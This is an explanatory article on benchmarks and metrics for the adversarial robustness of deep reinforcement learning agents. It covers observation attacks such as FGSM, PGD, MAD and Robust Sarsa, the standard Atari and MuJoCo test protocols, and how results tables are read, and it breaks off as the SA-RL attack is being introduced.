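# Benchmarks and metrics for the adversarial robustness of deep reinforcement learning agents

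## What it means to test an agent's robustness

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to make a series of decisions by trial and error. Each action changes the agent's surroundings, called the environment, and the agent receives a number, the reward, that measures how well it is doing. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the actions. These agents play Atari games above human level and make simulated robots walk, but small changes to their inputs can severely impair their performance. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) altered the screen images that game-playing agents received, changing each pixel's value by at most 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. In many cases, the agents' scores fell by half or more.

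Adversarial robustness is an agent's ability to keep performing when someone makes changes designed to hurt it. A benchmark for it combines an environment, a trained agent and an attack. The result is usually a single number, the agent's score under attack.

### States, policies and returns

A state is a full description of the environment at one step, such as the position and speed of every joint in a simulated robot. An observation is the information the agent receives about the state, such as a camera image or a set of sensor readings. Many papers on robustness assume that an unaltered observation reveals the whole state, and write s for both. The policy π is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It maps each observation either to one action or to a set of probabilities, where π(a|s) is the probability of action a given observation s.

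The return is the total reward the agent collects in one episode, meaning one run from start to finish. Training algorithms usually maximise a discounted version, in which later rewards count for less:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one, and a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. Test scores are more often undiscounted totals. Huang and colleagues, for instance, averaged these over ten episodes.

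Three training algorithms come up again and again in this literature:

- DQN (deep Q-network) estimates the discounted return that would follow each available action, and takes the action with the highest estimate.
- PPO (proximal policy optimization) shifts probability towards actions that turned out better than expected. As Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, explain, it clips its objective so that a single update gains nothing by moving the policy far.
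- SAC (soft actor-critic) trains a policy together with a network that estimates the value of actions, reuses old experience, and pays the policy a bonus for staying somewhat random.

### An attack on the observation

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a car that navigates by GPS. The car is at position s, but the attacker replaces the GPS reading with ν(s), a position slightly off. The policy picks the action that would suit ν(s), say a left turn. Because the car is still at s, it turns in the wrong place and ends up closer to a wall than it should be. At the next step the car starts from this worse position, and the attacker may alter the reading again.

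The attacker alters the agent's observations but not the car itself, so it can cause damage only through the agent's choice of action. As Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024) point out in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, an altered observation affects the rest of the episode only if it changes the agent's decision at that step.

The trained agent under test is called the victim. A threat model specifies what the attacker may change, by how much, how often and with what knowledge. The attack budget, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make to an observation at one step, in a stated norm and unit. A white-box attacker can use the victim's network to compute attacks. A black-box attacker doesn't have that network, but may train a substitute on the same task and try attacks that fool the substitute on the victim. Huang and colleagues found that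 this often works, but less well when the attacker knows less.

The nominal return is what the victim earns without any attack or disturbance, and the attacked return is what it earns under one particular attack. The gap between them depends heavily on the attack. Zhang and colleagues tested an ordinary PPO agent on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, using the same budget for every attack. The agent's nominal return averaged 3,168 over 50 episodes. Random noise reduced it only slightly, to 2,915, while an attack guided by a value network from the agent's own training reduced it to 1,799, and the strongest attack they tried reduced it to 734. All four figures are correct, but only the last is anywhere near a measure of how badly an attacker with that budget could hurt this agent.

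### Why an image classifier is easier to test

The basic attacks come from image classification, where testing is much simpler. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) measures a classifier's robustness by finding the allowed change to each image that most increases the loss (the measure of error), then averaging that loss over all images. An attack's success on one image doesn't affect the next, so the share of images the classifier still labels correctly under attack is a sensible score.

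Wrong actions in an episode can differ in how much they affect the return. One may have no effect, as when a car drifts a little on an empty road and corrects itself, while another may end the episode, so the number of wrong actions is a poor guide to the return. An attacker who wants the lowest return may also do best by doing little harm now and steering the agent into a worse situation. The attack that does the most harm at each step considered separately therefore may not do the most harm overall.

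An agent's test inputs aren't fixed, because its own actions determine which states it meets. Two agents under the same attack will soon face different observations. There is also no known best action in most states of a game, whereas a picture of a cat comes with the label "cat". Huang and colleagues got round this by assuming that the action the trained policy rated highest was the right one, and designing their attacks to steer the agent away from it.

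### The state-adversarial decision process

The standard formal model of a reinforcement learning problem is the Markov decision process: a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, transition probabilities and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Zhang and colleagues add one item to get the state-adversarial Markov decision process, or SA-MDP. For each true state s there is now a set B(s) of observations that the attacker may show in its place. In their experiments this is

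B(s) = {ŝ : ‖ŝ − s‖∞ ≤ ε},

which means that no single entry of the observation may be off by more than ε.

An attacker is then a rule ν that picks an observation ν(s) from B(s) for every state. Zhang and colleagues assume that the rule looks only at the current state and stays the same over time. The worst-case return of a policy π, starting from state s, is the lowest expected return that any such rule can cause:

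V_wc(s) = min over ν of E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | s₀ = s, each aₜ drawn from π(·|ν(sₜ))]

The minimum runs over complete rules, so it takes in attackers who plan ahead.

For a fixed victim, finding this minimum is a reinforcement learning problem. The attacker is an agent whose actions are false observations and whose reward is the victim's reward with the sign flipped. Zhang and colleagues use this to prove that a strongest attacker exists and need not randomise. In a tiny environment, a computer can find the minimum exactly by repeatedly updating the value of every state until the values settle. For their Humanoid robot, whose state has 376 numbers, the minimum can only be estimated, for example by training an attacker against the victim.

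Sampling noise aside, an attacked return can overestimate the victim's worst-case return but never underestimate it, because no permitted attack can push the return below the worst case. A weak attack makes the victim look more robust than it is, and readers can't tell from the return alone that the attack was weak.

### The three-state example

Zhang and colleagues use a game with three states and two actions to show how much nominal and worst-case returns can differ. In S1, action 1 gives no reward and leaves the agent in S1, while action 2 gives a reward of 1 and moves it to S2. In S2 and S3, action 1 gives a reward of 1 and leaves the agent in place, while action 2 gives no reward and moves it from S2 to S3 or from S3 to S1. (The paper's printed lists of transitions and rewards disagree on some of these moves, and this layout is the one that fits its reported values.) The discount factor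 is 0.99, and the attacker may show the agent any of the three states at any time.

Without an attacker, the best policy is to take action 2 in S1 and action 1 elsewhere, which earns 1 at every step for a return of 100. Now suppose an attacker shows the agent S2 whenever the true state is S1, and S1 whenever it is S2 or S3. An agent following the same policy in S2 sees S1, takes action 2, earns nothing and moves to S3. The same thing happens there, and it moves to S1. In S1 it sees S2, takes action 1, earns nothing and stays, so it never earns anything again.

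A policy that ignores the observation and chooses its action by coin toss picks the rewarded action half the time, so its return is 0.5/(1 − 0.99) = 50 with or without an attack.

| Policy | Nominal return from S1 / S2 / S3 | Worst-case return from S1 / S2 / S3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best without an attacker | 100 / 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| Coin toss | 50 / 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 / 50 |
| Always action 1 | 0 / 100 / 100 | 0 / 100 / 100 |
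| Always action 2 | 33.67 / 33.00 / 33.33 | 33.67 / 33.00 / 33.33 |

Of the eight deterministic policies, the six that use both actions all earn zero, because the attacker can always trigger the wrong action. The other two are in the last rows of the table. Zhang and colleagues draw two general results from this. First, in an ordinary decision process some deterministic policy is always at least as good as any random one, but this is not guaranteed under attack. Second, there may be no policy that is best from every state. Always taking action 1 cannot be beaten from S2 and S3, but it earns nothing from S1, where the coin toss earns 50.

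That second result matters for scoring because the ranking of two policies under the strongest possible attack can depend on where episodes start, which is part of the test setup and unrelated to the attacker. If episodes start in S1, the coin toss scores 50 and "always action 1" scores 0. If they start in a random state, the coin toss still scores 50, but "always action 1" scores about 67.

The example is extreme because the attacker can hide the state completely, while realistic budgets are meant to leave the observation roughly right. For such cases, Zhang and colleagues prove that the loss from the strongest attack is at most a constant times the largest shift in action probabilities that an allowed alteration can cause. They measure the shift by total variation distance, which is 0 for identical probabilities and 1 for probabilities that don't overlap. *A Unified and Constrained View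 of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) corrects an error in the constant, giving 2·R_max/(1 − γ)², where R_max is the largest reward in absolute size. For γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, that comes to 20,000 (the original formula gives 19,802). No policy in the three-state game can lose more than 100, so the bound is informative there only when the shift is below 0.005. The bound is a good reason to train policies whose actions barely change under attack, but it is far too loose to serve as a score.

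### FGSM and PGD

Most tests need an actual attack, and the simplest ones use the victim's own gradients. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method, FGSM:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Here x is the input, θ the network's weights, y the target output and L the loss. The gradient ∇ₓL gives, for each entry of the input, how fast the loss rises as that entry rises. FGSM keeps only the signs of the gradient and moves every entry by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. When Huang and colleagues applied FGSM to policies, they used the agent's most likely action as the target, so that raising the loss makes this action less likely. A DQN agent always takes its highest-valued action, which makes the gradient zero almost everywhere, so the attacker first turns the action values into smooth probabilities.

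For example, suppose an agent computes a linear score w·x with weights w = (2, −1, 0.5), and steers left if the score is positive and right if negative. For the observation x = (0.1, 0.4, 0.2), the score is 0.2 − 0.4 + 0.1 = −0.1, so the agent steers right. An attacker with ε = 0.1 wants to raise the score. The gradient of the score is w, whose signs are (+, −, +), so the attacker changes the observation to x′ = (0.2, 0.3, 0.3). The new score is 0.4 − 0.3 + 0.15 = 0.25, and the agent steers left.

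Changing each of the three entries by at most 0.1 moved the score by 0.35, because all three changes shifted it in the same direction. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that this effect grows with the number of entries. If each of n entries can change by up to ε and the weights have average magnitude m, the score can shift by εmn. The Atari agents of Huang and colleagues took in four images of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers. Even at ε = 0.001, a linear score over that many inputs can shift by about 28 times the average magnitude of the weights.

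Real networks are only roughly linear, and the best direction can change along the way. Projected gradient descent, PGD, therefore takes several smaller steps of size α and computes the gradient afresh each time. In the form that Mądry and colleagues use, it reads:

xᵏ⁺¹ = Π(xᵏ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵏ, y)))

The projection Π moves any entry that exceeds the budget back to the nearest allowed value. In the example above, with α = 0.05, the first step gives (0.15, 0.35, 0.25) and a score of 0.075, which is already enough to change the action. The second gives (0.2, 0.3, 0.3). A third would exceed the budget, so the projection returns it to the same point. For a linear score, PGD therefore ends where FGSM did. On a real network PGD is usually the stronger attack, as expected, since FGSM was designed to be fast rather than optimal (Carlini and Wagner, 2016, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of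 Neural Networks*).

There is decent evidence that PGD comes close to the best a gradient attack can do against image classifiers. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of five images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. I would not assume the same for agents, because PGD maximises disagreement with the policy's top-ranked action at one step, while the quantity of interest is the return over the whole episode.

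A RoadRunner agent that Zhang and colleagues trained for robustness shows the difficulty of testing it. The agent scored 44,732 under a 10-step PGD attack and 44,678 under a 50-step one, so the extra steps barely lowered its score. But only 47.5% of its actions were mathematically guaranteed to stay the same under any attack within the budget, and a different attack might still change the rest.

### What else an attacker can change

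Schott and colleagues list several targets besides observations. An attacker can alter the agent's chosen action before the environment carries it out, as a faulty or hijacked motor would. An attacker can also alter the dynamics, the rules by which one state leads to the next, for instance by changing a robot's mass or the friction of the floor. Such a change affects the next state directly, whatever the agent decides. Tampering with rewards matters only during training, because the agent no longer uses them afterward.

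An attacker can also be another player in a shared environment that uses legal moves, without falsifying any data, to create situations the victim handles badly. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) distinguishes all these cases from attacks on observations, and warns that some papers use "robust reinforcement learning" to mean robustness to changed dynamics. Two papers can therefore use the same phrase in their titles and test the same robot, but measure different kinds of robustness.

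### When two scores can be ranked

Even papers that study the same kind of attack are hard to compare. On the Atari game Freeway, Zhang and colleagues compare one of their agents with an earlier one trained by imitation. The earlier agent scored 32.53 under attack and theirs scored 30.0, but they note that the earlier agent faced 4 steps of PGD and theirs faced 10. Their agent also lost nothing relative to its nominal return of 30.0, while the earlier one fell from 32.93. Which agent is more robust depends on whether one measures the score under attack or the drop from nominal return, and on how the earlier agent would have scored against 10 steps.

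Testing two agents against the same attack doesn't establish which is more robust. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, found that the settings that make a learned attacker strongest against one agent are often ineffective against another. An attack tuned on one agent can therefore make another look more robust than it is. They also found published code that differs from the method described in its paper, and a coding error that carried over into later projects.

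Robustness scores from two papers are comparable only if the papers share a threat model, in which the attacker has the same target, the same budget in the same units, and the same knowledge. It is harder to say what else the papers must share in attack effort, victim training and number of runs before a higher score indicates a more robust agent.

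## The Atari and MuJoCo protocol most papers share

Most papers on attacked observations test their agents on the same four Atari games and a few simulated robots, with attack budgets that have barely changed since 2020. Before that, each study chose its own games, agents and budgets.

### The first attack studies

Huang and colleagues picked Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. They trained agents with DQN and with two methods that learn a policy directly, TRPO (a forerunner of PPO) and A3C (which runs many copies of the game in parallel). FGSM reduced the performance of all the agents, and DQN agents tended to be the most vulnerable. The attack did the most damage when it could concentrate its whole perturbation on a few pixels instead of changing every pixel slightly. In one Pong frame, it added a fake ball below the real one.

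At about the same time, Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, attacked an A3C agent that played Pong from a 42-by-42-pixel image. Random noise of up to 0.02 per pixel did little, while FGSM worked at 0.001. Altering every tenth frame, about 125 frames per episode, was not very effective. Altering about 120 frames worked much better if the attacker chose moments when the agent's value estimate was high, meaning that it was close to scoring. After further training on attacked frames, the agent withstood FGSM even with larger perturbations, but Kos and Song warned that slower and more thorough attacks might still succeed.

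Behzadan and Munir tried this kind of training on DQN agents in several Atari games, with little success. Zhang and colleagues report that it raised the score under attack in Pong only from −21, the lowest possible, to −5, where +21 is perfect. When they ran the method themselves and attacked the agent with 10-step PGD, it scored −21, and it scored only 10.1 without an attack.

In 2018, Pattanaik and colleagues applied the idea to robot control. Their attack takes several gradient steps and uses the critic, a network that estimates the value of actions, to find an observation that leads the agent to take a bad action. According to Zhang and colleagues, Pattanaik's team mostly tested the agents trained with this attack against changes in the environment, not altered observations. When Zhang and colleagues trained a PPO agent on Hopper with the attack active half the time, its nominal return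 was 174, against 3,168 for ordinary PPO. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* reports a much better agent based on the same idea, with a nominal return of 2,755. But its return under the strongest attack was 291, less than half of ordinary PPO's.

Even the two studies that attacked A3C agents on Pong using FGSM with ε = 0.001 are hard to compare. Huang's agent received 16 times as many input values as the other, so the same ε could shift its output much further.

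### The protocol from 2020

Zhang and colleagues tested agents on both Atari games and MuJoCo tasks in one paper, and published their code and trained agents. Their attacker may change each entry of every observation by up to ε. DQN agents play Pong, Freeway, BankHeist and RoadRunner under a 10-step PGD attack. Agents with continuous actions control robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator and are scored by their lowest average return across several attacks. Each average covers 50 episodes.

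The PPO experiments originally used Hopper, Walker2d and Humanoid. The 2021 paper on learned adversaries replaced Humanoid with HalfCheetah and Ant, and the usual set became Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant. The table gives the usual budgets, with the returns of ordinary agents for scale. The Atari returns are for DQN under PGD at 1/255. The robot returns are for PPO under the strongest of six attacks, or the strongest of five for Humanoid.

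| Task | Numbers observed | What earns reward | Customary ε | Nominal return | Attacked return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pong | Screen image | Winning points (losing one costs 1) | 1/255, later also 3/255 | 21 | −21 |
| Freeway | Screen image | Getting a chicken across a road | 1/255, later also 3/255 | 34 | 0 |
| BankHeist | Screen image | Robbing banks | 1/255, later also 3/255 | 1,308 | 56 |
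| RoadRunner | Screen image | Eating seeds while fleeing a coyote | 1/255, later also 3/255 | 45,534 | 0 |
| Hopper | 11 | Hopping forward, staying upright | 0.075 | 3,167 | 636 |
| Walker2d | 17 | Walking forward, staying upright | 0.05 | 4,472 | 1,086 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | Running forward | 0.15 | 7,117 | −660 |
| Ant | 111 | Walking forward | 0.15 | 5,687 | −872 |
| Humanoid | 376 | Walking forward, staying upright | 0.075 | 5,271 | 884 |

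On the 0-to-1 brightness scale, 1/255 is the smallest change that an ordinary 8-bit image can store. The 0.001 change used in early studies disappears when the image is rounded to 8 bits. A single frame at the usual 84-by-84 resolution has 7,056 pixel values. The 2020 agents saw only one frame at a time, while Huang's agents also received the three previous frames. A single frame of Pong doesn't show which way the ball is moving.

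The robots observe quantities such as joint angles and speeds. These come in different units, so the protocol first divides each by its standard deviation. A budget of 0.075 then means the attacker can shift any reading by up to 7.5% of its standard deviation.

How low an attacked return can go also depends on the robot's reward function. All of these tasks reward forward speed and subtract a small penalty for effort. Hopper and Walker2d also add 1 for every step the robot stays upright, and an episode ends when the robot falls or after 1,000 steps. Toppling a Hopper therefore stops it from collecting more reward, but it keeps what it has already collected. HalfCheetah has no such rule, so an attacker can make it run backwards for the whole episode and drive the return below zero. In the 2021 paper, the new learned attacker did this to both HalfCheetah and Ant, whereas an earlier attack had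 only brought the robots nearly to a halt. Returns of −660 on HalfCheetah and 636 on Hopper can therefore both be signs of complete failure, and a plain average of returns across robots would mean little.

These budgets are conventions, and some papers depart from them. Zhang and colleagues themselves used 0.2 for Ant agents trained with DDPG, another method for continuous actions. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained Walker2d agents at 0.075 instead of 0.05 and tested Atari agents at 1/255, 3/255 and 5/255. In *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022) used 3/255 for their main Atari results.

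Oikarinen and colleagues also tested agents on Fruitbot, Coinrun and Jumper, three games from Procgen, a benchmark that generates new levels automatically. The agents trained on 200 levels of each game and were then evaluated on the full range of levels, which tests whether robustness carries over to unfamiliar scenes. In Coinrun, the agent earns 10 for reaching a coin. On the full range, ordinary PPO averaged 6.65 without an attack, which means it succeeded on about two levels in three, and PGD at 5/255 cut its average to 3.36. The robustly trained agent averaged 6.66 without an attack and 6.67 with one. On the training levels, however, it averaged only 7.12 without an attack, compared with 8.31 for ordinary PPO.

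### The training methods in the results tables

Besides ordinary PPO or DQN, nearly every recent results table has rows for some of the following methods.

The SA regulariser (SA-PPO, SA-DQN), from Zhang and colleagues, adds a penalty to the training loss when a permitted observation can change the agent's action. For DQN, the penalty in state s is

max{ max over ŝ in B(s) and a ≠ a* of [Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a*)], −c }.

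Q is the network's estimate of an action's value, a* is the action with the highest Q in the true state, and c is a small positive margin. The bracket is positive if some permitted observation gives another action a higher Q than a*. The penalty stops falling once the Q of a* is at least c above that of every other action under every permitted observation. For PPO, the penalty is on the largest shift in the action probabilities.

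The inner maximum is hard to compute, and a gradient search may miss the worst observation. The alternative is to compute bounds on the network's output that hold for every permitted observation. These bounds always cover the worst case but may overstate it. On RoadRunner, under the same 10-step PGD attack, the agent trained with gradient search scored 20,402, less than half the score of the agent trained with bounds.

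RADIAL, from Oikarinen and colleagues, also uses output bounds, but its penalty depends on how costly a mistake would be. The loss is κ·L_nom + (1 − κ)·L_adv, where L_nom is the ordinary loss and κ sets the balance. For DQN, L_adv adds up over the other actions y

Qdiff · max(0, upper bound of Q(y) − lower bound of Q(a) + ½·Qdiff),

where a is the action taken and Qdiff is how much better a is than y (or zero if it isn't better). Suppose a has value 10, with bounds of 8 and 12. An action with value 6 and an upper bound of 9 costs 4 × (9 − 8 + 2) = 12. An action with value 9.8 and an upper bound of 11.8 overlaps with a far more, but costs only 0.2 × (11.8 − 8 + 0.1) = 0.78, because little is lost if the agent picks it by mistake. For PPO, RADIAL instead computes the loss as if the attacker had made good actions as unlikely, and bad ones as likely, as the bounds allow.

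ATLA (alternating training with learned adversaries), from the 2021 paper, trains an attacker together with the agent, updating one while the other stays fixed. Some versions give the agent a memory of past observations, which helps because a single altered observation no longer reveals the true state. According to *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025), this approach requires twice the training steps, and earlier work of this kind was limited to algorithms such as PPO that learn only from fresh experience. ATLA agents perform very differently under attack. On Ant, the agent with neither memory nor the SA penalty had a worst attacked return of 33, while the agent with both reached 3,765.

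WocaR-RL, from Liang and colleagues, aims for the same long-term view without training an attacker. It learns a second critic, Q_wc, which estimates an action's value on the assumption that an attacker will interfere at every later step. Its training target is

r + γ · min over a′ in A_adv of Q_wc(s′, a′),

where s′ is the next state and A_adv is the set of actions an attacker could trigger there, estimated from output bounds. The agent learns to prefer actions that score well on both the ordinary critic and this one. WocaR-RL also includes an SA-style penalty, with more weight on states where the choice of action matters most. On three of the four robots, it needed half the training steps of RADIAL and ATLA.

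The same row label can refer to different methods in different papers. In the 2026 results of Andam and colleagues, "WocaR-RL" appears to mean the worst-case critic without the SA penalty. That agent's lowest return under attack on HalfCheetah was −89. With the penalty, it was 4,397, and this combination is closer to what Liang and colleagues proposed.

### Reading a results table

Oikarinen and colleagues report these results for RoadRunner. All the robust agents trained at ε = 1/255.

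| Agent | Nominal | PGD 1/255 | PGD 3/255 | PGD 5/255 | GWC 1/255 | Certified actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary DQN | 43,390 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Ordinary A3C | 34,420 | 31,040 | 3,025 | 350 | 0 | 0% |
| SA-DQN | 45,870 | 44,300 | 20,170 | 3,350 | 0 | 60.2% |
| RADIAL-DQN | 44,495 | 44,445 | 39,560 | 23,820 | 45,770 | 99.4% |
| RADIAL-A3C | 34,825 | 31,960 | 29,920 | 31,545 | 31,885 | 92.3% |

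The nominal column shows no measurable loss in performance from robust training. SA-DQN leads RADIAL-DQN by 1,375, but each figure has a standard error of more than 1,100 over 20 test runs. Zhang and colleagues report standard deviations over 50 episodes after the same ± sign, so their ordinary DQN's ±7,066 on this game looks far less precise than the ±973 here. Their figure is equivalent to a standard error of about 1,000.

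At the usual budget of 1/255, SA-DQN and RADIAL-DQN are again tied. A3C keeps 90% of its nominal return without any robust training, while ordinary DQN scores zero. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that the A3C network's pooling layers dampen small input changes, and that its more random training made it more tolerant of an occasional odd action. Much of a defence's lead over ordinary DQN may therefore come from DQN's fragility.

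The next two columns show results at larger attack budgets than the agents trained for, where the scores of the two DQN methods diverge. RADIAL-A3C scores higher at 5/255 than at 3/255, although an attacker with the larger budget can do everything the smaller one allows. The difference may be noise, but it could also arise because PGD is only designed to change the agent's action, and the new action can happen to be better.

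At each step, GWC follows the lowest-valued action that the output bounds don't rule out under attack. SA-DQN scores zero on GWC but 44,300 under PGD. Either a better attack would ruin this agent, or the bounds are too loose to show that it is safe, and the table doesn't show which. The last column gives the share of actions that no attack at 1/255 can change, but not which actions those are. The 40% of SA-DQN's actions without this guarantee may include the ones that matter most.

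### For and against keeping the old protocol

The main argument for keeping the old tasks and budgets is continuity. Andam and colleagues still use budgets of 0.15 for HalfCheetah, 0.075 for Hopper and 0.05 for Walker2d, expressly so that readers can compare their results with earlier ones. Shared tasks and budgets also make it possible to correct one paper's results using another's. The 2021 paper reports a return of 2,908 for an SA-PPO agent on Walker2d under the worst attack. The 2020 paper has a Walker2d agent with the same nominal return and spread, almost certainly the same agent, and its attacks had already reduced the return to 2,076 at the same budget. Sampling noise aside, the lower figure is the better estimate of the worst case.

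Computing time is another reason to keep the set small. Andam and colleagues needed about 1,382 CPU-hours to run all their attacks against one method on one robot. At that rate, testing their eight methods on ten more robots would take about 110,000 CPU-hours.

The first criticism of this protocol is that it has few tasks and some have become easy. Oikarinen and colleagues suspect that earlier work chose the four Atari games because Q-learning does well on them, and Liang and colleagues call Pong and Freeway the simpler ones. In Pong, SA-DQN, RADIAL-DQN and even ordinary A3C all score a perfect 21 under PGD at 1/255 and 3/255, so that test can't rank them. PA-AD, a stronger attack that uses a learned attacker, still separates two of them. At 3/255, Liang and colleagues measured 18.7 for SA-DQN and 13.2 for RADIAL-DQN.

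Using a perturbation budget carried over from earlier papers can also determine which agent ranks first. Oikarinen and colleagues tested HalfCheetah agents with an attack that tries to change the action as much as possible. At a budget of 0.075, ordinary PPO ranked first with 5,179, ahead of RADIAL-PPO with 4,480 and SA-PPO with 4,179. At the customary 0.15, it ranked last with 1,484, while the other two stayed above 4,000. Results at 0.15 alone would not show that robust training lowered the agent's score at half that budget.

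Finally, researchers tune their methods on the same tasks they report. Andam and colleagues propose RaC-SA, which adjusts the weight of the SA penalty during training to keep the loss under attack within a chosen tolerance. They tried tolerances of 10%, 20% and 50%, and their main results use the best one for each robot: 50% for HalfCheetah, 20% for Hopper and 10% for Walker2d. Under the RS attack, the Walker2d agent scores 4,858 with a 10% tolerance but only 1,679 with 50%. Using 20% for all three robots would have lowered the scores only slightly, from 4,858 to 4,564 on Walker2d and from 4,802 to 4,435 on HalfCheetah. But someone with a new robot has no earlier attack results to guide the choice, and the usual tables don't show how well a method does with settings picked in advance.

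It is probably better to keep the old tasks as a point of reference and add others on which nobody has tuned the methods. Oikarinen and colleagues partly did this by running the Procgen games alongside the old set, but a year later Liang and colleagues went back to the four Atari games and four robots.

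## The case for scoring agents under a trained attacker

An agent's return under any given attack may overestimate its worst-case return, so a tester can keep trying to train stronger attackers against the agent and use its lowest return under any of them as its robustness score. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) supports this approach with evidence that an agent can do well under simple attacks and still fail completely under a carefully trained attacker with the same budget.

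### The attacker's decision problem

The approach rests on the theorem from Zhang and colleagues that finding the strongest attack on a fixed victim is itself a reinforcement learning problem. If the attacker shows the observation ŝ in true state s, the next state is s′ with probability

p̂(s′|s, ŝ) = Σₐ π(a|ŝ) · p(s′|s, a),

and the attacker's expected reward is

r̂(s, ŝ) = −Σₐ π(a|ŝ) · r(s, a).

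Here p(s′|s, a) is the environment's transition probability, and r(s, a) is the expected reward for action a in state s. Both formulas depend only on the current state and the attacker's choice, so the attacker faces an ordinary Markov decision process. The proof keeps the attacker inside B(s) by giving every observation outside it a penalty so large that choosing one is never worthwhile.

The worst-case return then satisfies

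V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a|ŝ) · [r(s, a) + γ · Σ p(s′|s, a) · V(s′)],

where the inner sum runs over next states s′. If a computer starts with V = 0 everywhere and applies the right-hand side repeatedly, each sweep over the states shrinks the largest error to at most γ times its previous size. In the three-state game, for the policy that always takes action 1, the estimate for S2 goes 1, 1.99, 2.97 and so on, reaching 99.3 of the true 100 after 500 sweeps.

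Such sweeps are impossible for a robot with 111 continuous sensor readings, but a tester can train the attacker with the same algorithms used to train the victim.

*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* uses a small grid world to show that agents without neural networks can also be vulnerable. The agent had an exact table of values, so its policy was optimal without an attacker, and it easily reached its target. When an attacker could shift the agent's apparent position by one cell, the best attack made the agent walk into a trap repeatedly. Making a network less sensitive to its inputs could not have helped, because the agent had no network. However, a policy that used past observations scored close to perfect against the same attacker.

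### MAD and Robust Sarsa

Zhang and colleagues introduced two attacks for agents with continuous actions. Both use gradients to choose each false observation separately, without solving the whole decision problem.

The maximal action difference attack (MAD) looks for the observation that changes the victim's action the most. Suppose the policy draws its action from a normal distribution with mean μ(s) and a fixed covariance matrix C. MAD then maximises

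(μ(ŝ) − μ(s))ᵀ C⁻¹ (μ(ŝ) − μ(s)) over ŝ in B(s).

This is twice the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two action distributions, a standard measure of how different they are. The C⁻¹ gives a shift more weight in a motor that the policy controls precisely. If the mean command to a motor moves by 0.3 and its standard deviation is 0.1, the shift contributes (0.3/0.1)² = 9. With a standard deviation of 0.3, it contributes only 1. The gradient is zero at the true observation, so the search first adds random noise, then climbs the gradient, clipping every step to the budget. MAD is simple because it needs no estimate of how good an action is, but the large change it finds may do little harm.

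Pattanaik's earlier attack uses a critic Q and adjusts the false observation ŝ to lower Q(s, π(ŝ)), the value of taking the misled action in the true state s. The original version computed the gradient as if ŝ were also the true state, and Zhang and colleagues found that correcting this made the attack more successful. PPO has no such critic and learns only V(s), the value of being in a state. An attacker can minimise V(ŝ) instead, but this finds an observation that looks like a bad situation, and the action that suits that situation may be harmless in the real one.

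Robust Sarsa (RS) trains a new critic for the attack. The tester runs the victim without interference and records each state s, action a, reward r, next state s′ and next action a′. A network Q then learns to minimise

Σ [r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]² + λ · Σ max over â near a of [Q(s, â) − Q(s, a)]².

The first term is the Sarsa rule, which makes the value of an action match its reward plus the discounted value of the next action. The second term, weighted by λ, penalises a critic whose estimate changes sharply when the action changes slightly, because the gradient of such a critic is unreliable. During the test, the attacker takes gradient steps on ŝ to lower Q(s, π(ŝ)) within the budget.

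The second term can make the attack much stronger. In Zhang and colleagues' tests of an ordinary PPO agent on Hopper, a critic trained without the term reduced the return to 2,757, while one trained with it reduced the return to 779. A DDPG agent balancing a pendulum kept its full return of 1,000 against a critic trained without the term, but got only 92 against one trained with it. On Humanoid, though, the PPO agent's return was lower against the critic trained without the term, at 716 compared with 1,036. Since no single setting works best everywhere, testers usually train 30 critics with different settings and report the lowest return.

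Sun and colleagues prove with small constructed problems that both methods can fail to find the strongest attack even when they optimise their own objectives perfectly. In one of these problems, with numbers added here for illustration, the victim starts at a fork. The left path ends the episode with a reward of 5, and the right path leads to a second choice, between rewards of 10 and 0. The victim goes right half the time, and then picks the 10 with probability 0.6. The attacker can shift each probability by 0.2.

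Without an attack, the right path is worth 6 and the victim's expected return is 5.5. An RS-style attacker with a perfect critic steers the victim left, because the critic values each action as if no attack would follow and so rates the right path higher. The victim now goes right with probability 0.3, and there the attacker cuts the victim's chance of getting the 10 to 0.4. The expected return is 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 4 = 4.7. An attacker that plans ahead accounts for its later interference, which lowers the right path's value to 4. It therefore steers the victim right, for an expected return of 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 4 = 4.3. MAD rates both directions equally at the fork, because both shifts change the action probabilities by the same amount.

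### SA-RL: learning the false observations directly

*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* trains an attacker to solve the full decision problem. Sun and colleagues call this attack SA-RL. At each step:

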